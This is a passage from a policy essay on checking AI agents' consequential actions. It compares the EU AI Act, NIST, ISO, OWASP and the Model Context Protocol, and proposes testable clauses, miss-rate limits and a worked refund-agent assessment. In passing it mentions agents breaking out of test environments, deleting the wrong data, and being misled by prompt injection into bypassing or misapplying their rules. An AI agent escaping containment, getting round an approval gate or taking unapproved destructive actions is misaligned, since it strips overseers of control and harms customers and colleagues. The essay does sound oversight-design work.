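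Security guidance is more specific, but it is only advisory. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes tool misuse in its top ten risks for agentic applications. Its recommended remedies include a policy check before a tool runs and human confirmation for destructive actions such as deletions and transfers. In 2026, several national cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on agentic AI that also recommends human approval for high-impact actions.

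#### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol connects agents directly to their tools, so its wording could affect more actions than any of these frameworks. The introduction to its November 2025 version includes a sentence on consent that is not a formal requirement: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." Hosts are the applications that run agents. Under the protocol's conventions, "must" creates a formal requirement only when it is in capital letters, and here it is in lower case.

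The detailed section on tools does use a capitalized term, but a weaker one: "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop". Under the same conventions, "SHOULD" allows exceptions when a developer has good reasons and has considered the consequences. An application that runs a deletion tool without asking for approval can therefore still conform to the protocol. According to the specification, the protocol also cannot enforce these principles itself.

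#### The texts compared

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it address agents? | Does it call for a check before an action runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not as a category | Only for remote biometric identification |
| Draft EU standard on human oversight | No, but following the recognised version would support a claim of compliance | Not in its headings | Among its headings, only for biometric identification |
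| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | No | No |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | No | Yes | No, it is a programme of work |
| NIST control overlays | Planned, and mainly relevant to federal agencies | Yes | They could, by selecting existing controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only for organisations that choose it or agree to it in a contract | No | No |
| Singapore's framework, version 1.5 | No | Yes | Recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions |
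| Joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies | No | Yes | Recommends human approval for high-impact actions |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | No | Yes | Recommends policy checks and human confirmation |
| Model Context Protocol | Only for developers who adopt it | Yes, through their tools | Recommends that a person can refuse a tool call |

The texts that address agents mostly recommend checks, and the only law in the table doesn't address agents.

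### Why the texts ask for so little

The best-documented explanation is that the EU left the details to standards, which then came late. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties gives the late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Leaving the details to standards explains why Article 14 is so general, but not why the draft standard meant to supply those details has no category for prior approval.

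The age of the texts explains part of the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier trace Article 14's wording on automation bias to the Commission's proposal of April 2021, before companies sold agents built on language models. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 date from 2023. OWASP, Singapore and the cybersecurity agencies wrote their guidance specifically for agents, and all of them recommend approval before serious actions. Age doesn't explain the gap in the draft oversight standard, which dates from 2026, except that the standard has to implement an older article. Nannini and colleagues add that the EU deliberately regulated systems by their use so that it wouldn't have to revise the law for each new design. Legislators might therefore have left agents out even if they had known about them.

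Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are designed to govern organisations, not individual actions, so a company that wants a rule about deletions has to find it elsewhere. The same is not true of the AI Act, which regulates products and, for biometric identification, controls what may happen after a particular output.

The burden of oversight clearly influenced at least some of these texts. IMDA openly weighs oversight against scale, and the European Parliament observed in an opinion that keeping a human in the loop isn't feasible in every case. The regulation of July 2026 refers repeatedly to the burden on companies. This burden is a good reason not to require approval for every action, but laws and standards should still require some check on the few that are irreversible, especially as a fixed rule can check an action in milliseconds.

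Weak evidence may explain why laws and standards require so little, but the drafting history doesn't confirm this. NIST was still asking for ways to measure agent security in 2026, and Dantas and colleagues gave most of the field's main claims their lowest rating. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14 may be so cautious because the psychology is unsettled. But legislators required two people to confirm a biometric identification even though the research on second reviewers is mixed. A lack of evidence better explains why no law or standard sets a maximum miss rate than why so few require a check.

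The remaining explanation is that lawmakers assumed human oversight would be enough. Article 14 calls for oversight particularly where risks remain after a provider has met the other requirements, which makes people the last safeguard. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complained that too many people regard oversight as "a panacea".

EU lawmakers knew about automation bias but chose a weak remedy. The Parliament's opinion warned that people may trust an AI system more than their own judgement, and referred to experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. But it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded in 2010 that training and instructions can't prevent it. The final text also leaves out the Parliament's reference to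 experiments, and the legislative record does little to explain the remaining wording.

### Do general duties already require these checks?

One argument against a special legal rule is that anyone who manages risk properly will check dangerous actions anyway. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the EU considers its existing rules sufficient for increasingly capable models. Soares also reports that, after several agents broke out of test environments, legal experts question how far regulators' powers extend.

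The argument is strong for high-risk systems, where general duties can be demanding. Article 9 requires providers to reduce foreseeable risks by design as far as is technically feasible. Providers can foresee that a recruitment agent with access to applicants' files will sometimes delete the wrong one, and a gate that blocks deletions or refers them to a person is feasible and cheap. A provider would struggle to justify leaving it out. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that any cybersecurity standard for agents with tools must address the agents' privileges. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace.

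General requirements also adapt better than detailed rules. If the EU had in 2021 required a person to approve each action of an AI system, it would have mandated the kind of check that let most dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment, where an automatic check stopped most of them.

A general duty doesn't specify how good the check must be. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds set in advance, but the providers choose the thresholds. One provider might accept a miss rate of 1% and another 50%, and both could document a careful process. For most of the uses in Annex III, no outside body reviews that choice before the system goes on sale. According to the regulation of July 2026, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessors.

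The Commission's scientific and ethics advisory groups called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for AI systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), which summarises their joint statement of 16 November. Including systems that are difficult to reverse would bring in many agents that the Act's list of uses leaves out.

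Article 9 doesn't cover the refund agent or the coding agent that deletes a colleague's branches, because neither is high-risk, so the argument from general duties hardly applies to them. Data protection law, liability for damage and contracts with customers may still give the agents' owners reasons to add a check. A business customer that wants a specific check will have to write it into the contract.

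## What a standard for these checks would have to specify

A standard that filled the gaps in today's laws and frameworks would have to state how good a check must be and what evidence would show that it is good enough. Safety standards for machinery, aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have done this for decades, and some of their methods would also work for agents.

### What older safety standards require

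IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic systems that keep machines and industrial plants safe. The IEC's guide to the standard (2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis first determines that the safety system must stop the blade within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. A risk assessment then determines how reliably the system must do this. The required reliability rises with the severity of the possible injury and with how often people lift the cover.

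The standard has four levels of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), whose limits Rausand lists in *Reliability of Safety Systems*. A system that has to act no more than about once a year must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 occasions at SIL 1, the lowest level, and on fewer than 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. For systems that act more often, the limit is an hourly rate of dangerous failures, which at SIL 1 is one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

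A standard for agents could borrow this method, but IEC 61508 would not be enough. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* describes the draft third edition, which has no requirements of its own against deliberate attacks such as prompt injection beyond the hazard and risk analysis, and doesn't treat human factors in detail. The draft covers two classes of AI software, the second only together with a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A language model used as a checker would probably belong to a third class, for which no adequate methods are known. A gate made of ordinary code fits the standard better. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the companion document also covers safety functions without AI that keep an AI system safe.

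DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has a supplement on when a proof may replace a test. The previous version, DO-178B, explicitly tied many of its objectives to tests, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). A developer who preferred a proof had to persuade the certification authority without objective criteria. The aviation standards body RTCA then published this supplement as DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). Developers can now get credit for a proof without first justifying it as an alternative method, according to *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*.

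This credit has conditions. Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 adds four objectives when a proof replaces tests of individual pieces of code. They concern faults that testing might have exposed, such as a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for. The software that produces the proof generally needs its own assessment, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*.

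Two other texts require evidence of how people perform, which a manual and a stop button would not provide. IEC 62366-1, which covers medical devices, requires the manufacturer to identify the situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm and then observe representative users in those situations with the finished design. NUREG-0711 guides the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of control room designs. It includes a validation in which operating crews work through realistic scenarios, usually in a simulator, and the applicant compares their performance with criteria set in advance.

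### Nine clauses that an assessor could test

No law or framework in the previous section contains all of the following clauses. "Covered actions" are actions that change something or release information.

| Clause | Testable wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | The firm lists every action the agent's credentials allow and gives each a harm class. Unlisted actions fall into the strictest class. | The list, compared with the live credentials and tool settings |
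| 2. No way round | No covered action takes effect without the gate's verdict, and the agent can't change the gate. | Attempts to bypass the gate from the agent's own account |
| 3. Same action | An action runs only with the exact arguments the gate checked, and only while the facts behind the verdict still hold. | Tests that change an argument or a record after the verdict |
| 4. Failure | If the gate, its data or the reviewer is unavailable, no covered action that needs them runs. | Tests that switch off each part in turn |
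| 5. Rules | A named person answers for each rule, and someone else validates it against the written policy. | A map from policy clauses to rules, and test cases that the rules' author did not write |
| 6. Miss rate | In each harm class, automatic checks miss no more than a stated share of dangerous actions, with 95% confidence. | Results on separate, held-out cases, with the false-alarm rate |
| 7. Reviewers | Where a person decides, the same limit applies to the person. No reviewer gets more requests a day than during the test. | Planted cases from normal working days, and daily request counts |
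| 8. Records | The firm can reconstruct any decision from its log. | The assessor's reconstruction of a random sample |
| 9. Changes | After a change to the model, tools, rules or approval screen, the firm repeats every test the change could affect. | The change log, matched with dated test results |

A test could show any of these statements to be false, but much of the current writing on agent governance can't be tested this way. For example, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) write in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* that high-risk actions "may require explicit human authorization", which an agent could satisfy without ever asking for authorisation.

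The evidence for clause 1 has to come from the live system because documents can be wrong. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose policy allows only reading but whose credential also permits writing. They add that firms with a mix of old systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach, and they recommend scrutinizing any such agent closely.

Clause 5 responds to the objection that proofs of narrow properties give false assurance, as with the refund formula that accepted a lookup of any reservation. The remedy DO-333 suggests is to let a proof replace test cases for a rule only if someone has also checked that the rules cover the whole policy and that the proof tool is dependable. The firm should also have to list what the proof assumes, such as that the order records are correct.

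### Setting the miss rate by severity

A standard could follow IEC 61508 and derive the permitted miss rate m from the harm and from how often it threatens:

m ≤ T / (N · L)

T is the tolerable yearly loss for a class of action, N is the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes in a year, and L is the average loss from each. The table applies this to a shop's refund agent, with invented figures and a tolerable loss of $1,000 a year in each class. The last column gives the number of independent test cases a check would have to catch, without missing any, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

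| Action | Dangerous proposals a year | Average loss | Highest miss rate | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $50 | 500 | $20 | 10% | 29 |
| Larger refunds, address changes, account deletions | 50 | $400 | 5% | 59 |
| Sending the customer list outside | 1 | $500,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

These limits are loose compared with IEC 61508. At 5%, two or three dangerous actions in the middle row would get through each year, while SIL 1 allows about one dangerous failure in 11 years. The looser limits are reasonable because a wrong refund injures nobody. An agent that controls machinery would need much stricter limits.

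The shop could hardly write 1,497 separate cases about leaking a customer list. A fixed rule that blocks every outside address is more practical, and the evidence for it would be a proof of the rule and attempts to bypass it. The rule should run separately from the shop's other checks. Under IEC 61508, a system with several safety functions must meet the strictest requirement for all of them unless they are sufficiently independent. By the same principle, a single classifier that judged both $20 refunds and exports of customer data would have to meet the 0.2% limit for both.

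The formula doesn't determine who chooses T. A firm can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, but the standard or a regulator would have to set T for harm to other people. If firms could decide how much harm to customers is tolerable, the standard would have the same weakness as Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which lets providers choose their own thresholds.

A gate that refused everything would also satisfy clause 6. Rausand says a safety system's two main functions are to act when danger arises and not to act when there is none. False alarms mostly hurt the firm itself, so a standard need not cap them. It should still require the firm to report them, because people tend to switch off a gate that often blocks harmless work.

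### Assessing the refund agent

Suppose an assessor spends a week with the shop and finds the following:

| Clause | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | All 31 actions that the credentials allow are on the list | Pass |
| 2. No way round | 40 bypass attempts, none successful | Pass |
| 3. Same action | The payment system rejected all 20 refunds whose card number changed after approval | Pass |
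| 4. Failure | No refund ran while the gate, the order database or the approval queue was off | Pass |
| 5. Rules | Every policy clause has a rule, and a second employee tested them on 60 cases | Pass |
| 6. Miss rate | Small refunds: no misses in 29 cases. Customer list: proved rule, no successful bypass | Pass |
| 7. Reviewers | At 25 requests a day, reviewers approved 9 of 60 planted dangerous requests | **Fail** |
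| 8. Records | The assessor reconstructed all 30 sampled decisions | Pass |
| 9. Changes | The shop repeated the affected tests after both model updates this year | Pass |

The reviewers missed 15% of the planted requests, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 27%, all of which is above the 5% limit. At a 15% miss rate, the expected loss is $3,000 a year, compared with $1,000 at the limit. The shop has an approval screen, a reject button and a reasonable workload, and nobody would have found the problem without planted cases. The result is still better than any in the four-screen study, so a standard with a 5% limit would probably rule out human approval as the only check on such actions.

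In this example, six of the nine missed requests were refunds that exceeded the price paid or went to a different card. A fixed rule can block both kinds before a reviewer sees them. That would leave three misses in 60, but the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. To show that the rule and the reviewers together miss no more than 5%, the shop would need at most three misses in 153 new cases. At two planted cases per working day, this would take 77 days. Until then, employees could make the larger refunds themselves.

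The shop has to run the new cases through the rule and then the reviewer. It can't test the two separately and multiply their miss rates, because both may rely on the same wrong order record. For industrial plants, Rausand counts two layers of protection as independent only if someone can show that no common cause would make both fail.

Hsu and colleagues also call for labour protections for reviewers and safeguards against using planted cases to punish them. A reviewer who fears punishment may refuse everything, which would make the test results look better but block legitimate refunds.

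#### The cost to small firms

If each planted case takes 15 minutes to write and check, 153 cases take about 38 hours, or roughly $1,500 at $40 an hour. That is a lot to spend to cut a yearly loss from $3,000 to $1,000, and it doesn't include the assessor's fee. The objection that such a standard would burden small firms is therefore serious.

IEC 61508 doesn't apply where a single system can provide all the safety functions and the required reliability is below SIL 1. Similarly, an agent standard could waive clauses 6 and 7 for any class of action where the loss would be tolerable without a check. A small shop whose agent proposes 20 wrong refunds a year, averaging $20 each, would lose at most $400 a year and wouldn't need to test that class. A larger shop could qualify by having software cap the agent's total refunds.

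Many small firms build their agents on another company's platform, so they could also share the cost of an assessment. Hsu and colleagues propose that an independent assessor verify the platform's controls once for every agent built on it. This would suit clauses 2, 3, 4 and 8, which mostly concern the platform's software. The shop would still have to list its own actions, validate its own rules and test its own reviewers. But one fault in the platform would undermine the assessments of all its agents.

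### What Policy Cards could contribute

An assessor could work faster if firms recorded their rules in a common format. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes one. A Policy Card is a machine-readable file that lists an agent's rules, each of which allows an action, denies it or requires escalation to a person. The card also records what evidence to log, how long to keep it and who must approve changes. A validator rejects cards with missing sections or impossible dates, and version numbers let an assessor compare one card with the next. The format would serve clauses 8 and 9 well and supply part of the evidence for clauses 1 and 5.

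A valid card can still contain faulty rules. Mavračić prints three from a card for a payments agent. Leaving out some conditions, they are:

- Allow a payment of up to £2,000 if the risk score is below 0.70 and the payee isn't new.
- Escalate if the risk score is 0.70 or more, if a new payee would get £1,000 or more, or if the location doesn't match.
- Deny if the payee is on a sanctions list or the customer's identity check has failed.

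None of these three rules covers a low-risk payment of £500 to a new payee. A £500 payment to a familiar payee from the wrong location meets the conditions for both "allow" and "escalate". The full card has more rules, which may resolve both cases, but the validator's published checks don't test for gaps or conflicts. A standard would have to require the gate to refuse any action that no rule covers and to apply the stricter rule when two conflict.

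The card's target for violations is also too weak for clause 6, which measures misses as a share of dangerous actions. The card instead allows up to 1% of all payment attempts to break the policy over 30 days. If only 1% of attempts are dangerous, a gate could let through every dangerous one and still meet the target. The card partly compensates by listing events that trigger an immediate review, such as a payment to someone on a sanctions list.

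Either a gateway or the agent itself may enforce the card. Only the gateway would satisfy clause 2, because an attacker who misleads the agent could also make it misapply its own rules.

### What certification by simulation could contribute

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes testing agents in simulation before release. A language model writes test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules, and another model grades the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval, and the system blocks the release of any agent that passes fewer than 80%. The resulting certificate applies to one version of the code, the model and the description of the rules. Changing any of them cancels the certificate, which fits clause 9.

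Simulation can also find faulty rules, as clause 5 requires. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers missed two matches with the United Nations sanctions list. The simulation then flagged the cause, an incorrect setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

A pass rate is much less suitable for clause 6 because it is an average. If 40 of 1,000 scenarios involve a dangerous payment and the agent fails all 40 but passes the rest, it still scores 96% and gets approval. Hsu and colleagues require a minimum result for each critical condition, which would prevent this.

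The test scenarios also covered only 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, although the framework requires 95%. Tuan and Sanyal put 25 faults into agents to see whether the tests would expose them. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scenarios, test runs detected 40% of the faults using their method and 48% to 57% using three simpler ones. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% needed for approval, and Tuan and Sanyal describe the thresholds as illustrative. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform they evaluated.

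Even a much better simulation could be used only to decide whether to release an agent. Each of the agent's actions would still need a check that could block it before it ran, and Tuan and Sanyal present their method as a complement to such controls.

### Fixing the performance or fixing the method

A standard can specify a result, such as a miss rate of at most 5%, or a method, such as approval by two people. Specifying a method can delay the use of alternatives, as happened with DO-178B. Its objectives referred to tests, and proofs had no regular route to certification until DO-333 in 2011, although Military Embedded Systems dates the first industrial use of tools for such proofs to the 1990s. An agent standard that required a person to approve every payment could likewise delay better automatic checks.

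Results are harder to verify than methods, however. An assessor may be able to inspect a method in an afternoon, but testing results takes many cases and can't practically demonstrate a very low miss rate. Firms could also choose easy cases, so an assessor would have to choose the cases or keep some of them hidden. It is probably best to prescribe the method in clauses 2, 3 and 4, which follow from principles that computer security has used since the 1970s, and the required result in clauses 6 and 7, where nobody yet knows which method works best.

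This division also answers part of the objection that it is too early for a standard. Evidence is still thin, so a miss-rate limit fixed today for every industry could prove unattainable or far too lax. But a rule that the gate must refuse actions when it fails need not wait. A first edition could require firms to measure and publish miss rates in a common form, and leave the limits to a later edition or to regulators in each industry. Hsu and colleagues plan to begin even earlier, by testing whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. They would stop at the next stage if the profiles proved too expensive or didn't help anyone make decisions.

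Agents also change much faster than standards. The current edition of IEC 61508's first part dates from 2010. Voting on its replacement, the third edition, closed in November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Clauses could stay valid that long if they name no particular model or product, but the results of the tests that support them can't. In Hsu and colleagues' example of a coding agent, the profile is valid for one month at most. The shop's test of its reviewers takes more than three months, so the agent's model could change before the test ends.

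The shop could plant cases continuously and report the results separately for each model, but it would rarely have enough cases to show that the 5% limit holds for the newest model. The stricter the limit, the stronger the argument for a check that doesn't depend on the model. The proof of the $500 payment cap, for example, holds whatever payments the agent proposes, so it remains valid when the shop replaces the model.
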